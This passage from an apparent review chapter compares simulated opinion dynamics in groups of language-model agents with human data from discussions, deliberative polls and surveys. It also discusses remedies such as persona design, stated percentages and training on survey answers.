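After the ten-agent simulations described earlier, some of the same researchers collected human discussions to compare with simulated ones. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) put 2,788 Americans into 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 topics on which Americans disagree, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Participants first gave a private opinion from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree) and explained it. They were then paired with each of the other three members for one round, in which both partners wrote a short public post and then chatted for four minutes. After the last round, everyone gave a private opinion again.

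The researchers then made an agent for each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, first private opinion, explanation and first post. They compared agents with people on three measures: the error in each opinion, the error in each person's change of opinion, and the error in how much the group's standard deviation changed. The first two are almost the same, because each agent starts with its human counterpart's opinion. The third can show that a group converged too much even when the individual errors are small.

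The table shows the average change in standard deviation within groups. The agents used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, before and after its training on human discussions.

| | Public posts | Private opinions |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Agents, untrained | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Agents, trained on human discussions | −0.11 | −0.06 |

In private, the untrained agents converged more than three times as much as people. The gap in public posts is less certain, since the standard errors (0.17 for people and 0.14 for the agents) are larger than the gap. But the researchers calculated these errors as if the starting and final opinions came from unrelated groups, which probably overstates the uncertainty. A DeGroot model fitted for comparison converged even more than the agents in public, at −0.37, so excessive agreement isn't unique to language models.

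#### What training on human discussions changed

The researchers trained the model to produce what a participant wrote next, given what that person had seen of the discussion so far. They tested it on unseen groups and, in a separate run, on 32 unseen topics. Training reduced the excessive convergence in both tests, and it also worked for Qwen3.5 4B and Mistral 7B.

People with extreme opinions often kept them, but the untrained agents moved too far towards the middle. One untrained agent went further. It was playing a participant who distrusted the mainstream news throughout, but it announced "a change of heart" and ended at the opposite end of the scale. The trained agent kept the participant's view. Training brought the overall pattern of opinion change much closer to the human one, although errors in individual changes remained. In private, the trained agents converged slightly less than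 people did.

#### Why a full simulation is harder

Chuang and colleagues tested the agents in two ways. In the easier test, an agent continued a real transcript, so everything it had read came from people. In the full simulation, the agents read what they and the other agents had written, and their errors were larger, even after training.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two people start 4 points apart, and in each round both move 10% of the distance towards each other, while the agents playing them move 20%.

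| Distance between the two | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Agents continuing the human transcript | 4 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Agents continuing their own transcript | 4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The human transcript puts the agents back at the right distance apart before each round, so their errors can't build up. A simulation of a new discussion has no human transcript to correct it. Good results at predicting the next message are therefore weak evidence of where a simulated discussion will end up.

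#### Are the agents too easily persuaded?

People in DEBATE tended to move towards their first partner's opinion, and untrained agents did so more strongly. The researchers see this as a possible cause of the excessive convergence. But the pattern could also arise without persuasion. An agent at the top of the scale can only move down, and its partner can't hold a higher opinion, so if the agent drifts towards the middle, it will seem to be following its partner.

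Experiments that put people and models in the same conversation avoid some of this difficulty. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), the average distance between a person's opinion and a chatbot's fell from 3.5 to 1.7 points, mostly because the chatbot's opinion changed. The people's opinions changed only 0.12 points more than those of a control group that read fixed statements, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result suggests that models change their opinions more readily than people do in conversation, although a chatbot talking to a user may be more accommodating than an agent playing a citizen.

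### A puzzle with a right answer

On a factual question, a group might converge because its members find the answer. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) compared human and simulated groups on the Wason card task, in which participants see four cards and decide which to turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers. Many people get it wrong. Shao took 100 human groups from an existing collection and gave each simulated agent one participant's answer from before the discussion. The agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash, either in its ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons before answering.

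Between 24% and 57% of the human groups ended in full agreement, depending on how Shao counted. About a fifth of the participants never wrote anything. For the lowest figure, Shao treated their last recorded selection as their final answer, so one silent person with an old answer could prevent full agreement. Agents almost never stayed silent, so a fair comparison has to account for this difference. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51% agreed fully, compared with 85% of the simulated groups in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the data, but another method, which used the answers people actually submitted in 98 groups, gave almost the same gaps.

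When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the reasoning agents still agreed in 99% of groups, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer, so the agents weren't simply better at finding the solution. Agents could also agree without discussion. When they could not see each other's messages on the original puzzle, full agreement fell from 87% to 31% in chat mode but only from 100% to 91% in reasoning mode.

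*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) also compared human and simulated groups on puzzles of this type. In both kinds of group, discussion improved the average member's answer more often than the best member's. But the simulated groups followed the majority more often, settled earlier and brought up less of the information that only one member had. A simulated group can therefore reach similar results to a human group through a different process.

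Shao also tried a question without a right answer, the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 people in five groups. The agents converged *less* than the people did. This is too little data to establish a pattern, and DEBATE found the opposite on a much larger set of contested topics. But the result is a reason to check, for each new task, whether agents agree too much or too little.

### The Italian election

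The previous comparisons covered discussions of less than an hour or a single puzzle. Political opinions form over weeks, among people who choose what to read and whom to follow. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues used Twitter data from Italy's 2022 election campaign to simulate this kind of environment.

Each run had 100 agents who posted, replied and followed each other for 21 simulated days. The researchers used the Twitter data to set the agents' political coalitions, how often they posted and how toxic their posts were. They tried two models, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.2 3B, in versions modified to discuss controversial topics without refusing. The network started with either no connections or everyone connected. A recommender system showed agents either popular recent posts, mostly from accounts they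 followed, or random ones. The researchers ran each combination ten times.

Opinions on the four topics (civil rights, immigration, nuclear energy and a benefit for people in poverty) generally drifted towards neutral. This happened with both models, both starting networks and both recommender systems, so none of these choices alone explains it.

The starting opinions were much less realistic than the other data. The researchers wrote one position per topic for each coalition and gave it to all its supporters. On nuclear energy, for example, all supporters of the right started strongly in favour and all those of the centre-left strongly opposed. Because the simulation began with this stereotyped split, the drift to neutral doesn't show how a realistic spread of opinion would have changed.

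Composta and colleagues compared the agents with a Friedkin–Johnsen model on the same network. The model often moved opinions in a similar direction, but gradually, whereas the agents changed in sudden steps. The steps may partly reflect the five labels that agents had to choose from. The similarity is not evidence that the agents were realistic, because the Friedkin–Johnsen model is a formula and the researchers had no later opinions from the Twitter users to check either against. If real supporters became more hostile to the other side as election day approached, the agents and the model would both be wrong.

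The researchers did compare the agents' behaviour with real data in other ways, such as by the share of replies that stayed within each coalition. With the smaller model and the popularity-based recommender, these shares had a median correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. But each correlation used only four data points, one per coalition, and about 91% of the correlations across all set-ups were not statistically significant.

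### A Korean deliberative poll

Testing a simulated change of opinion requires measurements of the same public before and after a discussion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) takes such data from a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll, which asked a citizens' panel whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6.

Before using it, they tested 640 personas based on Korean census data on eight other policy questions. Without discussion, the answers of six models were off by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. They then put the personas into groups of six, usually with three on each side, for three rounds of discussion. Nearly half the agents changed sides, but the groups reached nearly the same final positions when each agent wrote its statements without seeing anyone else's. With the main model, GPT-6-sol, groups that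 began unanimously in favour, unanimously against or evenly split also reached similar final positions on six of seven questions. Some groups ended with a majority for a position that none of their members had held at the start, a sign that the model has a strong default position.

The discussions had a small effect. Individual groups differed from their no-contact versions by 0.2 to 0.6 more agents out of six than two no-contact runs differed from each other. Someone reading the transcripts would not have noticed how small the effect was, because the agents replied to each other and gave reasons for both sides.

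#### Human and simulated changes side by side

For the Shin-Kori poll, Jang and colleagues gave each of 498 agents the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent. They chose respondents whose first answers, sex and age matched those of the panel, but in the main version they didn't tell the agents those first answers. The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of the arguments for each side, answered again, and then discussed the question in groups of six.

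The table gives the percentage in favour of finishing the reactors, among those who took a side, and the change at each stage.

| | Start | After information | After discussion | Change from information | Change from discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | +2.3 | −0.1 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | −6.0 | +3.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | −6.2 | −18.3 |
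| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | −4.6 | +10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | +5.3 | −3.4 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | −16.7 | +2.2 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | −27.6 | −18.4 |

Only Claude-Haiku-5.5 started close enough to the panel for chance to explain the difference. Information slightly raised support for finishing the reactors among the panel but lowered it with five of the six models. After discussion, a majority of the panel supported finishing the reactors, while a majority in all six simulated populations opposed it. As in the first experiment, agents who never saw each other's statements ended up close to those who did, at most 9 points away.

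The percentages leave out undecided people, so they don't show the largest change in the real panel. The share of members with no opinion fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. Counting everyone, support for finishing the reactors rose from about 37 to 57%, and opposition rose from about 28 to 39%. The discussion barely changed the balance between the two sides. When the agents could say they were undecided, between 11 and 67% did so at the start, depending on the model, and between 0 and 27% did so after the discussion. To match the panel's final answers, 13 to 29% of the agents would have had to give a different answer.

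The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The panel had study materials, expert presentations and a three-day session with moderators, while the agents read two paragraphs and spoke three times each. But a weaker treatment would normally lead to smaller changes, and most of the agents' changes were larger than the panel's. The wording of the summaries may also have favoured one side, because the summary against the reactors began with the Fukushima disaster and the one in favour began with construction costs.

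All six models could name the panel's real recommendation when asked directly, so their knowledge of the outcome might have affected the agents. Jang and colleagues ruled out this explanation by giving the plant a fictional name, which brought no model more than 2 points closer to the panel. Telling agents their respondent's real first answer helped more, mostly because the agents then kept to that side.

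The researchers also showed agents one argument against their current position and varied its stated source. With every model, fewer agents changed sides when the argument came from another participant than when it had no source. With GPT-6-sol, for example, 18% changed sides in the first case and 75% in the second. When the prompt presented the argument as the agent's own last statement, 93% changed sides. These results may be compatible with DEBATE, where agents followed their partners too readily. The source experiment has no human data, so agents could discount other participants and still be more persuadable than people. Drift to a default position could also explain much of the movement in both studies.

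### Why change is harder to match than a single survey

To match one survey, a simulation needs the right share of each answer in each group. Matching a change in opinion also requires the right direction, size and timing for every group.

Real changes in opinion are often small compared with the errors in simulated surveys. If a simulation is typically off by 5 points in each of two surveys, and the errors are independent, its estimate of the change will typically be off by √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. That is three times the change that information produced in the Korean panel. Errors that are the same in both surveys cancel out, so a simulation with the wrong starting opinions could still get the change right, but none of the six models did.

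A match in a single survey can also be misleading. After reading the summaries, Qwen's agents were only 2 points from the panel, but they had fallen 28 points while the panel had risen 2. The timing of changes can differ too, as the panel's balance of opinion changed mainly after it received information, while that of GPT-4.1-mini's agents changed most during the discussion.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) found similar errors using data from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 American voters. One set of questions measured hostility to the other party, such as the belief that its supporters aren't thinking clearly. Agents given the participants' demographic details answered these questions before and after reading a balanced policy briefing. The table shows the average change on a scale from 0 to 10.

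| | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

People became slightly less hostile. GPT-5.1's agents became more hostile, DeepSeek's agents hardly changed, and with three other models hostility fell five to seven times as much as it did in people. The errors also differed by party. Among people, hostility fell by 0.37 for Republicans and 0.07 for Democrats, but among GPT-5.1's agents it rose by about 0.4 for both.

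The human participants had also talked to each other and questioned experts, so some difference was to be expected. A more basic problem is that hostility fell by 0.75 with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini even when the researchers, as a control, replaced the policy briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. More than half of Gemini's improvement may therefore have had nothing to do with the arguments. Stereotypes about partisans, to which Wali and Tayyab attribute the models' errors, are unlikely to explain why unrelated articles reduced hostility.

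In both polls, the models can also be compared with the simplest prediction, that nobody's opinion will change. In America in One Room, this prediction is off by 0.21, less than any of the five models. In the Korean poll, it is off by 2.3 points for the effect of information and 0.1 for the effect of discussion, less than any of the six models at either stage. A simulated population that never changes its mind is useless for studying persuasion, but researchers can't yet use a simulation that does worse than this to predict how a public will respond.

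### What simulated groups can be used for

Researchers disagree about how much these failures should limit the method. Anthis and colleagues (2025) call simulation with language models a "promising research method" that could overcome practical barriers to collecting human data if researchers deal with problems such as bias and lack of diversity. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) discuss this view in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* and argue for stricter conditions. They would still allow simulation, but want researchers' claims to depend on how well the simulated population matches a human one.

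The limits they set on claims from a simulation depend on whether its mean and variance match those of human groups. If the mean is right but the variance is too low, they would allow claims about general patterns in the whole population, such as whether a group tends to split. They advise caution about exact percentages and warn against interpreting the path of any single agent. If the mean is wrong as well, we may learn nothing reliable about people from the simulation.

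The argument for allowing simulations of general patterns is that some of these patterns don't require much variety. In Thomas Schelling's classic model of segregation, separate neighbourhoods form even though all the agents follow the same simple rule. Other patterns depend on a few unusual people, such as the first to join a protest, and a population of average personas will miss them. Wu and colleagues therefore want more thorough checks when a research question depends on variety. Of the 21 studies they reviewed, 14 compared the simulation with human data. All 14 checked the mean, but only nine checked the variance, and most of those found it too low.

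The deliberative poll results suggest that these limits are still too loose for studies of opinion change. The direction of a change is a general pattern, yet five of the six models got it wrong when the Korean agents received information. A correct mean at the start would not have prevented this, since Claude-Haiku-5.5 began closest to the real panel and still moved 17 points in the wrong direction. To claim that a debate or a briefing would move the public one way, a researcher needs human data on a similar change as well as a good match with an earlier survey.

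Anthis and colleagues' optimism is easier to defend for uses that don't require the simulated population to be representative. A researcher could use simulated groups to find problems in the design of a discussion before recruiting people, or to generate hypotheses for a human experiment. Jang and colleagues suggest using them to find arguments that a real discussion might raise. Over three rounds, the number of distinct reasons each GPT-6-sol agent gave rose from about two to four on average, and three quarters of the agents gave reasons for both sides. An organiser could show a real panel a list of these reasons without assuming how many people hold each view. But the researchers had no record of human arguments to compare the list with, so it could leave out the reasons that matter most to a minority.

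## Changing the persona or the question

Most researchers who simulate a population can't retrain the model, but they can change the prompt. They can rewrite the personas, hoping that better descriptions will produce more varied answers. Or they can ask the model to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each option, instead of asking for individual answers.

### How much detail a persona needs

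If simulated people agree too much because their descriptions are too thin, longer descriptions should help. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tested five levels of detail:

- no persona, only "You are a helpful assistant"
- one sentence with an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher"
- occupation, name, age, race, gender and location
- a profile of about 60 words that adds education, income, marital status, religion and political leaning
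- the same profile with a life story of about 150 words

The personas at the last four levels described the same 20 people. Yao tested each level in three formats: a single answer, an interview with neutral follow-up questions, and a discussion among five personas. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions that real users had asked chatbots, on topics such as religion, gender politics and the ethics of AI. A language model then split the answers into separate opinions, and Yao used embeddings to measure how much the opinions differed in meaning.

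The sentence about occupation made opinions more varied with all seven models, and with most of them it produced more than half the improvement of the longest persona. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location didn't reliably help, and with three models it reduced variety. Human readers who compared 42 pairs of answers also found the occupation-only answer broader more often than the demographic one (38% of judgements against 29%), but this difference could be due to chance. The 60-word profile added almost nothing, and the life story added a little.

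Yao suggests that an occupation leads the model to draw on a wide range of text, whereas demographic details bring in stereotypes or make the model avoid anything that seems inconsistent with the description. The experiment can't show which details are responsible, because the third level added five of them at once.

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 had a negligible effect, as did asking the model to consider diverse perspectives. Giving the model one of five personalities worked better, but only about 37% as well as giving it an occupation. The temperature result fits Ziaei's test, in which survey-trained models put nearly all the probability on one answer.

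The effect of the life stories also depended on the format. Compared with no persona, they increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 82% in interviews and 46% in single answers, but by only 15% in group discussions, where agents read each other's messages. After allowing for chance, about half the kinds of opinion found in interviews were missing from group discussions, and vice versa.

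These results concern the range of ideas, not how many people hold them. Suppose 97 of a town's 100 residents support a new road and three oppose it because of the noise. A simulation with 50 supporters and 50 opponents would cover both views and score as more diverse than the real town, but it would put opposition at 50% instead of 3%. Yao did not compare the models' opinions with a human distribution, and acknowledges that the measures could give high scores to implausible or irrelevant opinions. The advice to start with an occupation therefore suits researchers collecting arguments, but may not suit those estimating support.

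### Who writes the persona

When a simulation needs long descriptions of thousands of people, a language model often writes them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how this affects the simulated opinions, using about a million personas and six open models. The simplest personas contained only an age, sex, race and state drawn from census data. In the second type, a model added facts such as income and occupation. In the third, it also added personality, ideology and leisure interests, and in the last it wrote a free-form biography.

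The more detail the model wrote into the personas, the further the simulated votes moved to the left. In a simulation of the 2024 American presidential election with Llama 3.1 70B, the census-only personas came closest to the real result. With the biographies, every state voted Democratic. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the models' training data presumably included those results. Outside politics, simulated people with more model-written detail were more likely to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers*, and to value the humanities above science and engineering, though the researchers had no human answers to compare with.

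The biographies were full of words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and they rarely mentioned hardship. Li and colleagues think this cheerful, emotional tone contributes to the skew. This is plausible, because a population with no unhappy people will lack the opinions that unhappiness produces. In this case, the one-sided collapse begins in the biographies, before anyone asks a question, and adding more detail to them makes it worse.

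Using demographic facts about real people avoids this problem, but models exaggerate how strongly those facts predict opinions. In the General Social Survey, Americans' political leaning explains only about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks. *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports that political leaning explained up to 67% of the variation among simulated people. Leading models exaggerated such links at least as much as a model with 8 billion parameters did. A company that used these simulated people to decide which group to target would have picked the wrong group in 50 to 72% of cases.

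In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) found a similar stereotype about reading. When asked about books that the *New York Times* had selected, real Democrats said they were "very unlikely" to read them 33% of the time, and simulated Democrats 13% of the time. The gap shrank considerably when the prompt also contained the group's real answers to five similar questions.

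Real opinions can therefore correct a stereotype that demographic details create. *Beyond Demographics* (2024), by Chuang and colleagues, builds on this idea with human belief networks, which show how opinions tend to go together. Park and colleagues base each agent on a two-hour interview with a real person. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* notes that interviews improve simulations by supplying data on individual respondents. Their main drawback is that the researcher has to recruit and interview those people first.

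### Stable differences instead of noise

Answers can vary because people differ or because each person answers at random. Suppose 100 simulated people split 50–50 on a tax. A researcher can't tell which is happening without asking the same people again. If half of them always support the tax and half always oppose it, nobody will change sides. If everyone flips a coin each time, about half will change sides.

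*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* uses this distinction to criticise the usual remedies. Across three models and three American surveys, ordinary demographic personas answered so closely along party lines that their opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Higher temperatures, backstories and instructions to hold mixed views weakened these correlations, but mostly by making the answers more random. In one survey, many respondents answered again ten days later, and 8.1% of their answers had moved to the other side of the scale. When Qwen3.8-27B was used with the usual remedies, 14.9 to 18.1% of answers switched sides, so a simulated panel would have shown a change of opinion that never happened.

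The researchers' own method gives each persona lasting reasons to depart from the party line:

1. Draw a level of political engagement, which is high for 25% of personas, medium for 35% and low for 40%.
2. Rate six values, such as tradition, security and achievement, as not very, somewhat or very important, choosing at random.
3. For each issue, state whether the person is more liberal, more conservative or about the same as people who share their general politics. Highly engaged personas get no such deviations, while those with low engagement get one on about 81% of issues.
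4. Read the model's token probabilities for each answer and sharpen them with a temperature of 0.15, so that the persona answers almost the same way every time. A 60–40 split becomes 94–6.
5. Shift the answers until the totals match published survey results, either overall or within each party, while keeping the personas in the same order along the scale.

The third step follows a long-standing finding in political science that engaged citizens tend to adopt their party's whole package of views, while others form opinions issue by issue. The fourth step sharpens the answers, which is the opposite of the common advice to raise the temperature. It works only because the earlier steps have made the personas different. When the researchers sharpened the answers of ordinary personas, those in each party converged on the party's typical answers.

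To compare the methods fairly, the researchers adjusted each method until its answers were 90% as consistent as people's. The table shows how far the correlations between answers were from those in people's answers, so lower numbers are better. The third column shows the error for a second sample of real people.

| Survey | Model | Second human sample | Latent predispositions | Best other persona |
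|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five policy areas | Qwen3.8-27B | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| Five policy areas | Gemma-4-26B | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| General Social Survey | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| General Social Survey | Gemma-4-26B | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Federal spending | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Federal spending | Gemma-4-26B | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The alternatives included the backstories of Moon and colleagues (2024), who prompt a model with "Tell me about yourself" and no instructions about who it is. They then infer each imaginary author's demographics and match the stories to real respondents. In the survey of five policy areas, these personas erred in the opposite direction from the demographic ones. Their opinions on unrelated issues were only about two thirds as correlated as people's, and their answers were about 60% as consistent.

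Longer prompts alone don't explain the improvement. Replacing the predispositions with hobbies and daily routines raised Qwen's error in the first survey from 1.68 to 2.10. But personas with predispositions can be too stable. With Gemma, only 0.4% of answers switched sides, compared with 7.4% with Qwen and 8.1% among humans.

These results are good evidence that lasting differences between people work better than random answers, but they don't show that the personas restore the spread of opinion on a question, because the fifth step forces the totals to match. The predispositions affect which people hold which opinions and whether they keep them. The fifth step also needs published results for each question, which a researcher with a new question doesn't have.

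The method is harder to use with models that don't reveal their token probabilities, because the researcher can't sharpen the answers. With GPT-6.1-Sol, its error was lower than the alternatives' when the researchers matched overall totals (2.47 against 3.91), but higher when they matched totals within each party (2.22 against 1.91).

Giving personas latent predispositions also does not make simulated people react realistically to messages. In a human experiment, framing government spending in terms of issues such as crime or health care changed opinions on the relevant item by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. When Qwen simulated the people, the change was 0.64 standard deviations for demographic personas and 0.39 to 0.48 for those with latent predispositions.

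### Asking for percentages

All of these remedies have the model play one person at a time. A researcher can instead ask about the whole group, such as what percentage of conservative women would choose each option. If 60% of them would agree with a statement, the model can answer "60%", whereas personas who all give the typical answer would produce 100%.

Meister and colleagues showed the difference with a biased coin. They told a model the probability of heads and had it simulate a flip, but its token probabilities were often far from the number in the prompt. The model came much closer when it stated the probability or wrote out 30 flips. The researchers then tried all three methods on political opinions, attitudes in different countries and interest in books. The table shows the average percentage of answers that would have to change to match the human distribution.

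| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.9 | 27.8 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24.4 | 32.8 | 49.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.1 | 31.8 | 45.5 |

Giving every option the same share would have scored 36.3, which is better than the token probabilities did. The comparison puts the sequences at a slight disadvantage, because even 30 random draws from the real distribution would be off by 11.5 on average. People who guessed the distributions for two of the three sets of questions scored 25.0, against 20.4 for GPT-4's percentages. Meister and colleagues don't find this reassuring, since people are known to be bad at guessing what their political opponents think.

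Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested the approach on 84 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. For each group and question, GPT-4o-mini either played 20 individuals, who also gave reasons for their answers, or stated percentages in one call.

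The percentages were closer to the human distribution in 77% of the 1,680 comparisons. On average, the standard deviation was 0.42 too low for the individual answers, often because all 20 were identical, and 0.04 too high for the percentages. The individual answers were sometimes closer when nearly all real people agreed, because the percentages gave too many people a minority view.

The errors in the percentages were also more predictable. A statistical model given only the wording of the question, the group and the type of prompt explained about half of the variation in how far the percentages were from the human answers, even for questions it had not been trained on. This could help a pollster decide when to survey real people instead. For the simulated individuals, the same approach did worse than assuming an average error every time. But the survey came out seven months before GPT-4o-mini's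 training data ends, so that data may include summaries of the results.

*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) combines the approaches. Each persona states percentages, and the researchers average them, as Doudkin did with his panels.

#### The 85% collapse rate

*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) reports that 85% of populations made of separate agents collapsed. In each of 20 tests, 40 agents based on Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey each chose an option in an imagined situation. The same model also estimated the percentage of the whole population that would choose each option. Özkan counted a population as collapsed if the share of agents choosing their most popular option was more than 15 percentage points above the model's largest estimate. This measure doesn't use any human answers. On average, the agents' most popular option had 69%,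 while the model's largest estimate was 36%.

The 85% is therefore evidence that the two methods usually disagree, but not that the percentages are right. If 70% of real Turks would choose the favourite option, the agents would be more accurate. The agents agreed most in situations with one sensible choice, where real people might also agree. But 96% of the agents also chose the same option on a matter of taste in food, where such strong agreement is harder to justify.

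A separate comparison with human survey answers does support the percentages. With three models, they improved the match with the human distribution by 7 to 10 points out of 100, but they overcorrected the spread, raising the ratio from 0.40–0.56 to 1.26–1.37. Ziaei's test of stated probabilities with GPT-4o overshot by a similar amount. Özkan reduced the ratio to 1.11 with an adjustment that narrows the distribution without moving its mean, and this also improved the match. Changing the temperature between 0.3 and 1.3 left the ratio at about 0.5, and backstories lowered it to 0.20–0.37.

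#### When percentages look better than they are

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, also found that stated percentages are too even. They measured evenness by entropy, which is higher when answers are more equally divided. On the World Values Survey, entropy averaged 0.77 for people, 0.83 to 0.87 for stated percentages and 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities.

Percentages that are too even can match a divided public by luck. When Liu and colleagues asked OLMo-3.1-32B for percentages without naming a country, Mongolia was the second-closest match among the 66 countries and regions in the survey. The model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost equally among the options. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, GPT's answers on one outcome kept much more of the human spread than Gemini's or Claude's,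 but GPT's average and the shape of its distribution were still wrong.

Stated percentages may also match real results because the model recalls them. In Özkan's study, the percentages the model stated were within about 5 points of the result of a past national election, while the separate agents gave the largest party 88% of the vote instead of 43%. But the election predates the end of the model's training data, and Özkan attributes the match to recall. Asking for percentages may therefore work best on questions that pollsters have already asked, where a simulation is least needed. The percentages were also sensitive to the prompt's wording: changing an irrelevant detail moved the average opinion by 1.49 points on a ten-point scale, more than the 1.13 points from a relevant change.

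### Several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who blame typicality bias for much of the loss of variety, propose a prompting method called *Verbalized Sampling*. The researcher asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is, rather than a single answer. The method should work because a narrowed model still gives the most typical response, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set. In creative writing, it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as an ordinary prompt.

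The test closest to a simulated discussion used conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate part of a $2 payment to charity. A model played the person being persuaded, with a persona taken from a real participant. At each turn it wrote several possible replies with a probability for each, and software picked one at random or according to those probabilities. This brought the donations closer to the real distribution than an ordinary prompt did, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model trained on the human conversations.

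Verbalized Sampling can therefore simulate an individual in a conversation, which a table of percentages can't do. But each conversation had only one simulated target, so the test doesn't show whether the members of a group would stay different from one another.

The probabilities in Verbalized Sampling may not be what helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all possible answers in one list worked about as well or better. When GPT-4o produced up to 100 answers to simple questions, an ordinary list covered 92.8% of the correct ones and Verbalized Sampling covered 87.2%. But a list is not enough for an opinion survey, because it doesn't show how many people hold each view.

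### Turning percentages back into people

A table of percentages isn't enough for a study that needs individual agents to join a discussion, answer a follow-up question or react to a campaign message. Researchers can create these agents by drawing each one's opinion from the table. If the model estimates that 50% oppose a policy, 20% are neutral and 30% support it, software can assign those opinions to 100 agents in the same proportions and write them into the personas. Meister and colleagues recommend leaving the draw to software, because models often can't sample from a distribution that they can describe. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) instead proposes a prompt that helps the model do the sampling itself.

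With purely random assignment, a committed environmentalist might end up opposing every climate policy. Özkan therefore combines each option's share of the population with how well it suits the character:

probability of an option ∝ share of the population × fit with the character

Suppose the fit is 0.2 for opposing the policy, 0.3 for neutrality and 0.5 for support. Multiplying by the shares above gives 0.10, 0.06 and 0.15, which scale to a 32% chance that this character opposes the policy, 19% that they are neutral and 48% that they support it. The method needs only one call to the model per question, however large the population is. But the totals will differ from the stated percentages if the characters overall fit one option better than the others.

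When agents need opinions on several issues, matching the real percentages on each question doesn't make the agents realistic if the software draws every answer independently. The latent predispositions paper also tested a sampler with no language model, which drew each answer separately from the real percentages for the person's party. The distribution of answers to every question was right, but opinions on unrelated issues were only about half as correlated as people's, and the answers were only 13% as consistent as people's. Each agent has to keep the opinion it receives, and something about the agent has to connect its opinions to each other.

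Drawing the starting opinions well also doesn't stop them from changing once the agents talk. When Liu and colleagues had three models represent national groups, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the one with the highest token probability on 37% of questions. So an agent given a popular opinion from the table may start with a view that the model would not normally give in that role. The agent could then drop that view. In experiments by Probine and colleagues, agents put almost no weight on their assigned opinions, even though the prompt kept repeating them.

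Liu and colleagues reduce this conflict by averaging the two distributions, using a weight adjusted for each model and set of questions. Across six models, the combined distribution had the same top answer as the token probabilities 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for the stated percentages. But its distance from the human distribution rose from 28.8% to 33.8%. This makes the method poorly suited to simulating a public, because it brings the starting opinions closer to the model's usual answers at the expense of accuracy. Telling agents to dismiss opposing views might make them keep more accurate starting opinions, but the effect of such an instruction varies in strength from model to model.

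## Training models on human answers and steering their internal states

Researchers who can download a model have more direct remedies than a better prompt. They can train it on real survey answers until its probabilities for each persona match what people said. Or they can leave the model as it is and adjust the numbers it computes while it reads the prompt and writes an answer.

### What to train for

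Suppose that 60% of the people who fit a persona answer "yes" to a question and 40% answer "no". The simplest training examples each contain the persona, the question and one real person's answer. Training reduces the *cross-entropy*, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's answer. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, the average over the whole group is

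cross-entropy = −0.6 · ln(q) − 0.4 · ln(1 − q)

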